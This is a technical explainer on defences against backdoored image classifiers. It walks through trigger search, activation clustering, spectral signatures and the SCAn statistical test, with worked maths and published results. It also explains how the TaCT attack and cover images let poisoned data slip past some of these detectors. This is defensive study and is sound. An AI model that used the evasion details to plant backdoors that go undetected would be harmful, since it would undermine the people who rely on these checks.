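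The dispute matters little for ten classes and a great deal for a face recogniser. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, using one graphics processor. At that speed, the different searches would take:

| Model | Classes | One run per target | N log₂ N runs | One run per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 22 minutes |
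| GTSRB | 43 | 10 minutes | 57 minutes | 7 hours |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 5 hours | 2 days | 9 months |
| MegaFace | 647,608 | 109 days | 6 years | 194,000 years |

These times are a rough guide. A run for one pair uses fewer pictures and may finish sooner, but large networks are much slower. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours to scan a single ImageNet model for source-agnostic backdoors. It also did not finish scanning a 23-class model within 15 hours. Such a model has 506 pairs.

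Wang and colleagues do not spell out their divide-and-conquer algorithm. A natural version would take half of the classes as possible sources, search for a small pattern that moves all of them to the target, and keep halving whichever group yields one. This works only if a group containing the source class yields an unusually small pattern. Under TaCT, it usually won't. If stop signs are the source class and share a group with 20 other classes, the pattern has to move all 21, so its norm looks ordinary. The search can't discard either half and has to continue down to single classes, so the computation again scales as N².

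Tang and colleagues cite the recall of 6.5% as evidence, but they measured it with all the classes in one group, which is the hardest case for the search. It does not show how small a group would have to be before the trigger stood out. Their experiment with the five models suggests that a group of two classes, one of them the source, would be small enough, because the norm became noticeably small once the trigger worked on half of the pictures. Testing the sources two at a time would halve the number of runs, but the number would still grow with the square of N, so Tang and colleagues are probably right about models with many classes.

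The remaining way to save time is to abandon unpromising searches early. For models with many classes, Wang and colleagues stop each search after about ten steps and finish only those with the smallest patterns so far. Shen and colleagues found that the true target can still have one of the larger patterns at that stage, in which case the program permanently discards it. This shortcut was correct for only 58% of models from TrojAI, a public backdoor-detection competition.

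K-Arm is modeled on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. It first screens out unlikely pairs of source and target classes, then searches for a trigger pattern on each remaining pair for two rounds. After that, it usually spends each round on a pair whose pattern is small and has been shrinking quickly, but it sometimes picks at random so that pairs that started slowly get another chance. This avoids completing thousands of unpromising searches, but the number of pairs to screen still grows quadratically with the number of classes.

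Searching by pairs also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of innocent pairs, it would raise about 90 false alarms on a single GTSRB model. Some would come from signs that look alike. In one clean TrojAI model, Shen and colleagues found a small pattern that turned class 4 into class 20 because it resembled the symbol in the middle of class 20. They filter out such cases by also running the search in the opposite direction. Similar signs are easy to turn into each other, whereas a planted backdoor normally makes only one direction easy. The check removes many of the false alarms but requires a second search for each pair checked.

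## Why clustering and spectral tests within a class miss the attack

A defender who has the training data can search it for the attack images instead of searching for the trigger. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, check each class for the separate groups that attack and normal images may form, and neither requires a clean set.

### Activation clustering

The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, computes the representation of every training picture and sorts the representations by label. Chen and colleagues then process each class in three steps:

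1. They reduce each representation to ten numbers by independent component analysis (ICA), which replaces the original coordinates with a few new ones that are as statistically independent as possible. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well.
2. They split the class into two clusters with 2-means. This procedure assigns every picture to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its pictures, and repeats until nothing changes. Its goal is the smallest total squared distance between the pictures and their centres.
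3. They check whether the split means anything, because 2-means also splits a clean class in two.

One such check is the silhouette score. For a single picture, let a be its mean distance to the other pictures in its own cluster and b its mean distance to the pictures in the other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A picture with a = 4 and b = 5 has a silhouette of s = 0.2. The score of the class is the mean of s over all its pictures. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.

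Chen and colleagues computed silhouette scores for ten classes of digits, road signs and film reviews, each with and without poison. The clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and the poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for a defender with no trusted data. The lowest poisoned score came from a class of warning signs that also contained mislabelled stop signs and speed-limit signs. This class scored 0.09 with or without the poison, even though 2-means had separated the attack images from the normal ones almost perfectly. A correct split can therefore have a low silhouette score if the clusters are broad.

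They preferred a slower check called exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed pictures. If the cluster contains the stickered stop signs, the new network has never seen them under the wrong label and will classify most of them as stop signs, which reveals that they were mislabeled. This check distinguished poisoned from clean data in all ten classes.

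### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use a single direction instead of ten and do no clustering. For each class, the defender

1. subtracts the mean representation r̄ of the class from every representation,
2. finds the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class spreads most (its first principal component),
3. gives each picture the score τ = ((R(x) − r̄)·v)²,
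4. and removes the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of attack images they expect.

The defender then trains a new network on the remaining pictures. The procedure doesn't determine which class is infected, so the defender discards pictures from the clean classes too.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Attack images showing planes raised the largest singular value of the bird class from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. The attack images had evidently created a new direction of greatest spread. In the main experiments with 500 attack images in a class, at most seven remained after the removal step, and the trigger had almost no effect after retraining.

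They also proved a condition under which the method works. Let p be the share of attack images in the class, with p < ½, and let d be the distance between the centres of the attack and normal images. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

d² ≥ 6σ²/p

then some threshold on the distance from the mean along v separates the groups, in the sense that less than a share p of the normal images lie above it and less than a share p of the attack images lie below it.

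The proof uses the fact that the gap between the two centres adds p(1 − p)d² to the class's variance along the line joining them. If this term is much larger than σ², the direction of greatest spread must point roughly along that line. Under the condition above, at least two-thirds of the squared distance d² lies along v.

For p = 0.05, the centres must be about 11σ apart, and for p = 0.1, about 7.7σ. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method can work with smaller gaps. But σ measures the spread of the groups in their widest direction, even if that direction is unrelated to the trigger.

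### When the class spreads most in another direction

Suppose a class contains 800 normal images and 200 attack images, and each image's representation has only two coordinates. The horizontal coordinate depends on the lighting and has a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. The vertical coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but its mean is 5 units higher for the attack images.

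| Direction | Variance within each group | Variance from the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (lighting) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Vertical (trigger) | 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4 | 5 |

A horizontal line halfway between the centres would put all but about six of the 1,000 images on the correct side. But the class spreads most horizontally, so v is horizontal, and the two groups look the same along it. Removing the 300 images with the highest scores takes out about 60 attack images and 240 normal ones, no better than removing 300 at random. The gap between the centres would have to grow from 5 to more than 12 for v to become vertical, and to more than 27 for the guarantee to apply.

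2-means also fails on these coordinates. Splitting the class into bright and dark halves lowers the mean squared distance to the nearest centre from 30 to about 14, whereas splitting it into attack and normal images lowers it only to 26. 2-means therefore separates bright from dark, leaving about 100 attack images in each half. The silhouette score doesn't reveal the attack either, because the vertical gap adds distance within each half as well as between the halves. If anything, the gap makes the score slightly lower than it would be for a clean class.

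Clustering can work if the defender first rescales both coordinates to a variance of 1. The gap then accounts for 80% of the vertical variance, and the best split separates attack images from normal ones. ICA programs often include such a step. The *fastica* function in the scikit-learn software library, for example, has an option that gives every component a variance of 1. However, scikit-learn first projects the data onto the principal components with the most variance. A defender who keeps ten components out of 512 therefore loses the direction that separates the groups unless enough of it lies within those ten.

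The example is not a freak case. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that the components with the largest variance do not necessarily contain the most information about the distance between two groups. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found the same problem in CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors other than TaCT. In one of them, the attack and normal images were indistinguishable along the top principal components but came apart in a plane where the representations had less variance. (Their own detector first rescales the representations by an estimate of the normal images' spread.)

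Removing the wrong images can even strengthen a backdoor. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes a case in which all the attack images lie close to the centre along v, so removing the images with the highest scores can only raise the attack images' share of the class. Hayase and colleagues measured this effect with 125 attack images and a one-pixel trigger. The attack succeeded 62.7% of the time without a defense and 83.4% of the time after they applied spectral signatures and retrained the network.

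An attacker could hide the gap by making the class broader or by making the gap smaller. Broader classes barely weakened detection in the original tests. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and still removed every attack image. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still separated attack from normal images with F1 scores above 0.99. They suspect that a network doesn't learn to represent 7s and 8s very differently if it never has to tell them apart.

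TaCT, with its cover images, narrows the gap between attack and normal images. Qi and colleagues computed the silhouette score on CIFAR-10 using the true division into attack and normal images, which a defender would not know. The score was 0.47 for an ordinary patch trigger and 0.29 for TaCT. With TaCT, the two groups were closer together relative to their spread but had not merged.

### Activation clustering against TaCT

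Tang and colleagues ran activation clustering on 1,376 GTSRB models and 320 CIFAR-10 models for each kind of backdoor, and used the silhouette score to decide which classes were infected. The table shows the share of uninfected classes they had to flag to catch a given share of the target classes.

| Target classes caught | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
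|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| 99% | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 47.8% |

At the 95% level, a defender would have to investigate about 33 of the 42 clean classes in a traffic-sign model and about two of the nine in a CIFAR-10 model.

These figures come from Tang and colleagues' own implementation and apply only to the silhouette check, which Chen and colleagues had found less reliable than exclusionary reclassification. Exclusionary reclassification is slower and would probably not have helped much if 2-means mixed the two groups. Removing one mixed cluster leaves attack images in the other, so the new network learns the backdoor again and gives the removed attack images the target label.

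Chen and colleagues proposed a third check, comparing the sizes of the clusters, but it would fail even if clustering separated the attack images from the clean ones perfectly. They found that clean classes usually divide into roughly equal halves, and they treat an unusually small cluster as suspect. But 800 attack images make up 47% of an average-sized GTSRB class, so a correct split would also produce two nearly equal halves.

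Results may also differ between implementations. The version in BackdoorBench, a software collection for testing backdoor attacks and defenses, reduces the dimension of the representations with principal component analysis instead of ICA.

### Is the spectral method a special case of clustering?

Tang and colleagues give no numbers for spectral signatures under TaCT. They call the method "a special version of AC" that uses two principal components instead of ten independent components, conclude that it must also fail, and omit the result for lack of space. Their closest evidence is a test of general outlier methods, including k-means and principal component analysis, which produced many false positives on the target class of a single infected model.

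The argument is weak because the spectral signatures method uses one component, not two, and ranks images by their distance from the mean without clustering them. Each method can succeed where the other fails. In the lighting example, 2-means finds the attack images after rescaling, while the spectral score never does.

In the opposite case, a class has 990 normal images and 10 attack images, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and a gap of 6 between the two groups. The gap adds 0.36 to the variance along its own direction, which is enough to make that direction v. The attack images lie about 6 units from the mean and almost all the normal ones lie within 3, so discarding the 15 images with the highest scores removes all ten attack images. But separating the attack images lowers the mean squared distance by only 0.36, while splitting the normal images in half lowers it by about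 0.64. 2-means therefore splits the normal images and leaves the attack images inside one of the halves.

Hayase and colleagues saw differences in both directions when they compared the spectral method with ordinary 2-means on CIFAR-10. They helped 2-means by choosing the right cluster for it, and then removed pictures from that cluster at random. With 500 attack images and a one-pixel trigger, the attack's success rate after retraining was 0.4% for spectral signatures and 82.0% for 2-means. They also tried attacks in which every poisoned picture keeps a correct label but contains distortions that make it hard to classify without the trigger:

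| Distortion | Poisoned pictures | Caught by spectral signatures | Caught by 2-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small overall (ℓ₂) | 250 | 250 | 140 |
| Small overall (ℓ₂) | 125 | 1 | 17 |
| Small at every pixel (ℓ∞) | 250 | 250 | 245 |
| Small at every pixel (ℓ∞) | 125 | 0 | 24 |
| Blend made by a generative network | 250 | 47 | 78 |
| Blend made by a generative network | 125 | 28 | 20 |

For the first two kinds of distortion, the spectral method went from complete success to almost complete failure when the number of poisoned pictures was halved. Such a sharp drop is expected from the geometry, because p(1 − p)d² shrinks with p until another direction has the largest variance. The results for 2-means followed a different pattern, which suggests that neither method is just a version of the other.

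The argument holds for spectral signatures, because a gap visible along the first principal component is also visible within the first ten, so if the ten contain no gap, the method must fail. But the high false positive rates of activation clustering show only that 2-means and the silhouette didn't reliably find a gap, not that there was none. When Qi and colleagues later tested both methods on TaCT itself, spectral signatures removed 62.9% of the attack images and activation clustering removed 33.1%.

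Spectral signatures would still have struggled in Tang and colleagues' GTSRB experiments, because when attack images make up 47% of a class, the mean lies almost halfway between the two groups. Even if v pointed from one centre to the other, both groups would be about equally far from the mean, and squaring the distance removes the sign that shows which side each image is on. A defender who expected 800 attack images would also have to remove 1,200 images from every class, but the average GTSRB class has only 912.

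## Modelling each representation as class identity plus shared variation

Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine one class at a time. If a class's images spread out widely in some direction, a defender who looks only at that class can't tell whether the cause is lighting or a batch of mislabelled stop signs. SCAn first uses images from all the classes to measure how much images of the same class normally differ, then looks for a class that doesn't fit that pattern.

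### The model and its two assumptions

Tang and colleagues write the representation of an image x from class t as

r = R(x) = μ_t + ε

The identity component μ_t is the same for every image of the class. The variation component ε changes from image to image and contains the effects of lighting, pose, expression and so on. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions:

μ_t ~ N(0, S_μ) and ε ~ N(0, S_ε)

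The between-class covariance S_μ describes how class identities are scattered, and the within-class covariance S_ε describes how images are scattered around their class identity. The identity and variation distributions both have mean 0 because the defender first subtracts the average of all representations.

The model rests on two assumptions:

- **Two-component decomposition:** a representation is the sum of two independent parts, the identity and the variation.
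- **Universal variation:** the variation follows the same distribution in every uninfected class and among the normal images of the target class.

The second assumption, universal variation, is much stronger than the decomposition alone, which rules out very little because any representation can be written as a class mean plus a remainder. Universal variation means that the representations of speed-limit signs vary around their class mean in the same directions, and by the same amounts, as those of yield signs. If that is true, a defender can measure the variation on trusted images of any class and apply it to a class that may be poisoned.

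An infected class has two identities, μ_1 for the normal images and μ_2 for the attack images, and each image's representation is one of these plus ε. This goes slightly beyond the second assumption, universal variation, which Tang and colleagues state only for normal images. Their model also requires stickered stop signs to vary around their own centre the same way ordinary signs do.

### What the other classes add

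The lighting example from the discussion of spectral signatures shows how this model helps a defender. In that example, the infected class had a variance of 25 horizontally and 5 vertically, and the gap between attack and normal images contributed 4 of the vertical variance.

A defender who has also measured the clean classes knows that the normal variances are 25 horizontally and 1 vertically. Dividing each variance by its normal value gives 1 for the horizontal direction and 5 for the vertical, so the direction with the gap now stands out.

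Rescaling the class by its own covariance would not have this effect, because it would give the class a variance of 1 in every direction. The defender would then have to find the gap from the shape of the distribution alone, which is feasible with two directions to check but much harder with 512.

The other classes are also hard for an attacker to influence. Tang and colleagues observe that TaCT changes the distribution of representations in the target class but hardly changes the distribution across all classes.

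### Origins in face recognition

The idea of separating identity from variation comes from face recognition. *A Unified Framework for Subspace Face Recognition* (Wang and Tang, 2004, not the Wang and Tang who developed SCAn) splits the difference between two face pictures into three parts: intrinsic difference, which distinguishes one person from another; transformation difference, which comes from changes such as expression and lighting; and noise.

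Their experiments used two pictures each of 1,195 people. They used 495 of these people to measure how pictures of the same person differ, and tested recognition on the other 700. Comparing the pictures directly was 84.1% accurate. A Bayesian method that gives less weight to the directions in which pictures of the same person vary reached about 93%, and its main step became much less accurate without this weighting. The variation learned from the first group evidently applied to the second group too.

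Chen, Cao and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Face Revisited*, dropped the noise term and modelled each face instead of the difference between two faces. Their model is x = μ + ε, where μ and ε have independent normal distributions. They used it to decide whether two pictures show the same person. SCAn uses the same model to test whether the images in a class share one identity or have two.

These results support the assumption of universal variation for faces, but neither group used neural network representations. Wang and Tang used the pixels of aligned pictures, and Chen and colleagues used hand-designed texture measurements. Tang and colleagues assume that a well-trained network removes most of the noise and strengthens the identity and variation parts.

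### Estimating the two covariances

A defender observes only r, the sum of μ and ε, and knows neither the identities nor the two covariance matrices. An expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the identities from the matrices and computing the matrices from the identities.

**The expectation step** estimates the hidden parts from the current matrices. For a class with m images, it stacks the representations into one long vector **r** = [r_1; …; r_m] and the hidden parts into another, **h** = [μ; ε_1; …; ε_m]. The two are related by

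**r** = **Th**

where **T** consists of zeros and identity matrices and simply adds μ to each ε_i. All m images share the same μ, so their representations are correlated. The covariance matrix Σ_r of the long vector **r** has S_μ + S_ε in each block on the diagonal and S_μ in every other block. The covariance matrix Σ_h of **h** has S_μ in its first diagonal block, S_ε in the other m, and zeros elsewhere. For normal distributions, the expected value of the hidden parts is then

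E(**h** | **r**) = Σ_h **T**ᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ **r**

The difficulty is inverting Σ_r. SCAn applies the same formula to the training data, where an average GTSRB class has 912 images with 512 numbers each, so Σ_r would have 466,944 rows. Fortunately, the inverse has the same regular pattern as Σ_r, with F + G in each diagonal block and G in every other block. The product of Σ_r and its inverse must be the identity matrix, which gives one equation for the diagonal blocks and one for the rest:

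(S_μ + S_ε)(F + G) + (m − 1)S_μG = I

(S_μ + S_ε)G + S_μF + (m − 1)S_μG = 0

Subtracting the second from the first leaves S_εF = I. Putting the result back into the second equation gives G:

F = S_ε⁻¹

G = −(mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹ S_μ S_ε⁻¹

The largest matrix to invert now has 512 rows, regardless of how many images the class contains. *Supplemental material for “Bayesian Face Revisited”* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2012) shows that, for representations of d numbers, the computation falls from the order of d³m³ to d³ + md².

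The estimates of the identity and the variations are

μ = Σ S_μ(F + mG) r_i, summed over the m images

ε_j = r_j − μ

The bracket F + mG simplifies to (mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹, so the estimated identity is the class mean multiplied by mS_μ(mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹.

**The maximisation step** sets S_μ to the covariance of the estimated identities and S_ε to the covariance of the estimated variations. The algorithm repeats the expectation and maximisation steps until the matrices stop changing.

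In general, EM can converge to different solutions from different starting points. Chen and colleagues tested this by estimating the matrices on pictures of 2,995 people and then comparing pictures of other people. Four starting points, including one with both matrices random, gave accuracies of 89.3% or 89.4%. Computing the two covariances directly from the class means, without EM, gave 87.8%.

### A one-dimensional example

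Suppose each representation is a single number, with a between-class variance s and a within-class variance e. The estimated identity is then

μ = class mean × m·s / (m·s + e)

With s = 4, e = 1 and m = 3, the factor is 12/13. If the three images of a class have a mean of 2.6, the estimate is 2.4. The estimate is closer to 0, the mean of all classes, because the average of only three images still contains some of their individual variation.

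With one image the factor is 4/5, and with 912 images it is 0.9997. The identity of a traffic-sign class in the training data is therefore almost equal to the class mean. The correction matters more for MegaFace, where a class has about six images, and in directions where images of one class vary more than the classes differ. If s = 1 and e = 4, the factor for six images is 0.6.

The example also shows an error in the supplement by Chen and colleagues. Its general derivation counts m other images in the class instead of m − 1, so it has m + 1 where Tang and colleagues have m. In the example, this would make the factor 12/17 and the estimate 1.84 instead of 2.4. The supplement's formula for two images has the correct factor of 2, and the error becomes negligible in large classes.

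The maximisation step is also simplified, which may be why both groups call their algorithm "EM-like". A standard EM algorithm would add the remaining uncertainty about each μ and ε to the covariances. In the example, that uncertainty has a variance of s·e/(m·s + e) = 4/13, or about 0.31. Because the simplified step omits this variance, the algorithm converges to roughly s = 3.87 and e = 0.68 instead of the true values of 4 and 1, even with an unlimited number of classes.

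The estimated within-class variance is about a third too small because each class has only three images. With 23 images per class, the shortfall would be about 4%. The shortfall probably does little harm in SCAn, since SCAn uses the same S_ε for every class and evaluates each class relative to the others.

### How much clean data the estimate needs

The defender estimates S_μ and S_ε on the clean set, so that attack images can't distort them, and then uses the matrices to find the identity of each class in the training data. Tang and colleagues varied the size and quality of the clean set:

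- In their main experiments on GTSRB, ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace, they used a random 10% of each dataset.
- When they compared SCAn with other detectors on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 clean images from the test set.
- In a separate experiment with 2% attack images and 1% cover images, a clean set of 0.3% was still enough to distinguish the target class.
- With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss infected classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. With 18%, it could handle 21 infected classes out of 43.

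A percentage means something quite different for each dataset:

| Dataset | Images in a 10% clean set | Average per class | Images in a 0.3% clean set | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3,921 | 91 | 118 | 2.7 |
| ILSVRC2012 | 128,117 | 128 | 3,844 | 3.8 |
| MegaFace | 401,941 | 0.6 | 12,058 | 0.02 |

A class with only one clean image provides no information about variation, because there is no second image to compare it with. If every person in MegaFace had six images, a random 10% sample of the images would include at least two images each of about 74,000 people, which is plenty, but a 0.3% sample would include at least two images each of fewer than 100 people.

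Chen and colleagues say that good training data should be "wide" and "deep", with many people and enough images of each. Width determines how well the defender can estimate S_μ, and depth affects the estimate of S_ε. MegaFace is wide but shallow. CIFAR-10 is deep but has only ten classes, which can differ along at most nine directions. This is a minor problem for SCAn, because S_μ has little influence on the estimated identities when a class has thousands of images.

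Gao and colleagues see "a slight contradiction" in requiring clean data for a defense against poisoned data collection. Aseervatham and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* that the clean dataset may itself be compromised.

Tang and colleagues tested this possibility by adding contaminated images to the clean set. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class were contaminated. To see what such contamination does, suppose that the attack images lie 5 units from the normal ones, in a direction where the normal variance is 1. If 17% of the images in every class are attack images and all the gaps point the same way, the estimated variance in that direction rises to

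1 + 0.17 × 0.83 × 5² ≈ 4.5

The gap then looks like 2.3 standard deviations instead of 5, which makes the attack harder to detect. But if only one of 43 equally large classes is contaminated, the effect is averaged over all of them, and the estimated variance is only 1.08.

By the same arithmetic, a defender with no clean set could estimate S_ε from the training data. If attack images made up 46% of one of 43 classes, the estimate would be about 1.14. Estimating S_ε this way becomes risky when there are few classes or the attacker targets many of them. Cover images would distort the estimate further, because they add the trigger to the ordinary variation of the cover classes.

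### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

Splitting a class into two groups and testing for contamination both require S_ε⁻¹, which may not exist if the clean set is small. Two points in a plane always lie on a line, so their estimated variance at right angles to that line is 0. Similarly, 118 images vary in at most 117 directions. If each image's representation has 512 numbers, the estimated variance is 0 in at least 395 directions, and inverting the matrix would require dividing by 0.

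A neuron that outputs 0 for every clean image causes the same problem, however many images there are. This can easily happen in the GTSRB network, because its penultimate layer replaces all negative values with 0. (For the same reason, the representations can be normally distributed only approximately.)

One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Wang and Tang note that most methods of this kind begin with a principal component analysis to avoid the problem, and Chen and colleagues reduced their measurements to 2,000 components. For a backdoor detector, as described earlier, the discarded components may contain the gap between attack and normal images. Another common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance so that none is 0.

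The Python code released with SCAn instead uses a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variance in each direction where it is above 0 and gives the other directions a weight of 0. The code can then run with any number of clean images, but it ignores all differences between images along directions where the clean images don't vary. If the gap pointed in a random direction, 118 clean images would capture on average less than a quarter of its squared length. SCAn's success with 0.3% of clean data suggests that the gap lies mostly in directions where clean images also vary.

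An estimated covariance matrix can have an inverse and still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 512 directions, and the defender has 1,000 clean images from 43 classes. For normally distributed data, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.07 to about 3.0. The inverse then gives some directions about 40 times as much weight as others, although all should count equally.

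Wang and Tang saw a similar effect on faces. When they divided each principal component by its spread, recognition was most accurate with about 150 components and grew less accurate as they added more. They explain that the later components contain mostly noise, which the division magnifies. This matters to defenders who use BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.scan*, a separate implementation of SCAn, because they choose both the number of clean images and the layer that supplies the representations. A wider layer needs more clean images for an equally reliable estimate.

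### Where shared variation is plausible

Faces are the most natural example of shared variation. Anyone can smile, turn their head or stand in poor light, and these changes affect different faces in similar ways. Traffic signs may be an even better example, because they are flat and rigid, and images of the same sign differ mainly in lighting, distance, blur and viewing angle. But the GTSRB classes with few images contain only a handful of physical signs, so their measured variation may differ from that of other classes by chance.

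Even faces don't fit the model perfectly. On MegaFace, Tang and colleagues found that classes containing both baby and adult pictures of the same person looked more anomalous under SCAn than other clean classes, though far less so than infected ones. The model assigns one identity to each clean class, but baby and adult pictures of the same person arguably show two.

The assumption that variation is the same in every class is harder to defend for general objects. ILSVRC2012, for example, has classes for beagles and restaurants. Beagles differ in pose and background but have similar shapes and markings, whereas two restaurants may have almost nothing in common. Training may reduce this difference by making the representations of restaurants more similar, but the remaining variation may still differ between the two classes. Gao and colleagues also warn that the requirement of equal variation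 "may not always be satisfied".

If the assumption fails, the method can raise false alarms or miss backdoors. Suppose that in some direction one clean class has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 4, and that the shared estimate is 2.5. The second class may cause a false alarm because it spreads about as widely as two equal groups that each have a variance of 2.5 and whose means are 2.4 units apart. A real backdoor could be harder to detect in the first class, since the gap between attack and normal images would first have to make up for the class's unusually small variance.

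Tang and colleagues present SCAn as a method for tasks in which the variation has the same distribution in every class, such as face and traffic-sign recognition. But in their tests it also detected TaCT on CIFAR-10 and ILSVRC2012. The distributions therefore do not need to be exactly the same, as long as the gap between attack and normal images is large compared with the differences in variation between clean classes.

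## Splitting a class in two and testing for contamination

Once the defender has estimated the within-class covariance S_ε, SCAn divides the representations of each class in the training data into two groups and measures how much better two groups fit than one. Tang and colleagues point out that this takes N runs, one per class, whereas a search over pairs of source and target classes needs about N². The runs can still be slow. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, reports that SCAn takes 550 seconds on GTSRB and 11.2 hours on ILSVRC2012.

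### The untangling loop

A defender who knew which images were attack images could average each group to find the identities μ₁ and μ₂. A defender who knew the identities could assign each image to the closer one. SCAn starts with neither and alternates between the two tasks:

1. Give every image in the class a random label, 1 or 2.
2. Estimate μ₁ and μ₂ from the images with each label, using the same formula as for the identity of a whole class. In large groups, the estimates are almost equal to the group means.
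3. Compute the direction v = S_ε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).
4. Compute vᵀr for every image and compare it with the threshold t = ½(μ₁ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₂). Images above t get label 1 and the rest get label 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no image changes groups.

(The published rule has the inequality in step 4 the other way round, which swaps the names of the groups but leaves the split unchanged.)

The direction in step 3 comes from linear discriminant analysis, a method for separating two labelled groups. It maximises the ratio of the squared distance between the projected means to the spread of the projected groups. This normally requires a covariance matrix for each group. Under the assumption of universal variation, both matrices equal S_ε, so the loop only has to find the two means and the labels.

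In the earlier lighting example, the normal variance is 25 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the attack images lie 5 units higher than normal images. Suppose the random labels produce two groups whose means differ by 0.5 horizontally and 0.2 vertically. Then v = (0.5/25, 0.2/1) = (0.02, 0.2), which is nearly vertical although the means differ mostly horizontally. Relabelling the images along v puts most attack images in the same group, so the next pair of means differs much more vertically.

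The threshold t lies halfway between the two means, so step 4 assigns each image to the nearer mean in Mahalanobis distance, √((r − μ)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ)). The unit of this distance is one standard deviation of the normal variation. The loop is therefore essentially the 2-means procedure from activation clustering, applied to representations rescaled by the variation measured on clean images.

Like 2-means, the loop can end in different splits depending on the starting labels, and some of these splits may be unrelated to the trigger. In *PiDAn*'s experiments, SCAn marked around 60% of the poisoned images as poisoned but also around 40% of the clean ones, which is not much better than a random split. A defender can reduce the risk from a poor start by running the loop from several sets of starting labels and keeping the split that fits best.

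### The statistic J

SCAn then compares two hypotheses about the class:

- **H₀:** the representations come from one normal distribution, with mean μ_t and covariance S_ε.
- **H₁:** they come from two normal distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance S_ε.

The statistic J is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the data under H₁ and under H₀. Because the covariances are equal, everything cancels except the squared Mahalanobis distances:

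J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_c)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ_c)], summed over the images of the class

Here c is the label, 1 or 2, that the loop gave the image. J is large if the images lie much closer to their group means than to the mean of the whole class.

To see what J depends on, suppose a class has n images, a share p of them attack images, and the loop has separated the groups correctly. Let d be the Mahalanobis distance between the group means. If all the means are plain averages, then μ_t = (1 − p)μ₁ + pμ₂, which lies at a distance pd from μ₁ and (1 − p)d from μ₂.

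For any group, the sum of squared distances to some point equals the sum of squared distances to the group's own mean, plus the number of images times the squared distance from that mean to the point. J subtracts the distances to the group's own mean, which leaves

J = n(1 − p)·p²d² + np·(1 − p)²d² = n·p(1 − p)·d²

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which introduces a later detector, derives the same result in the form (n₁n₂/N)·d², where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clean and poisoned images and N = n₁ + n₂.

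The term p(1 − p)d² is the variance that the gap adds to a class, measured in units of the normal variation. It is largest at p = ½, so J, unlike spectral signatures, works well on a class that is nearly half attack images.

The number of attack images matters a great deal. For a class with 5,000 clean images, as in CIFAR-10, the correct split gives:

| Distance d between the groups | J with 150 attack images | J with 1,000 attack images |
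|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,311 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 3,641 | 20,833 |
| 10 | 14,563 | 83,333 |

### A clean class also has a large J

Any cloud of points can be cut in two, and the points will then be closer to the means of the two halves than to the mean of the whole. Take a clean class whose representations are single numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, and cut it at its mean. The halves have means of about −0.80 and +0.80, so p = ½ and d ≈ 1.60, and

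J = n × ¼ × 1.60² ≈ 0.64·n

The exact factor is 2/π, so J is about 3,183 for 5,000 images with no attack images among them. That is close to the 3,641 in the table for 150 attack images at a distance of 5, and well above the 1,311 for a distance of 3.

Statisticians know this problem from testing clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes it as "double dipping", because the analyst uses the same data to form the groups and to test whether they differ. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) note that ordinary tests for a difference in means then produce too many false positives, and they derive a corrected p-value.

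With 150 attack images, the loop may not keep the correct split even if it starts there. At d = 5, again in one dimension, about 31 of the 5,000 normal images lie beyond a cut halfway between the means, so the loop assigns them to the attack group. This shifts that group's mean towards the centre, which moves the cut and adds more normal images. This repeats until the group contains all the attack images and about 1,640 normal ones. J is then about 4,500, higher than for the correct split.

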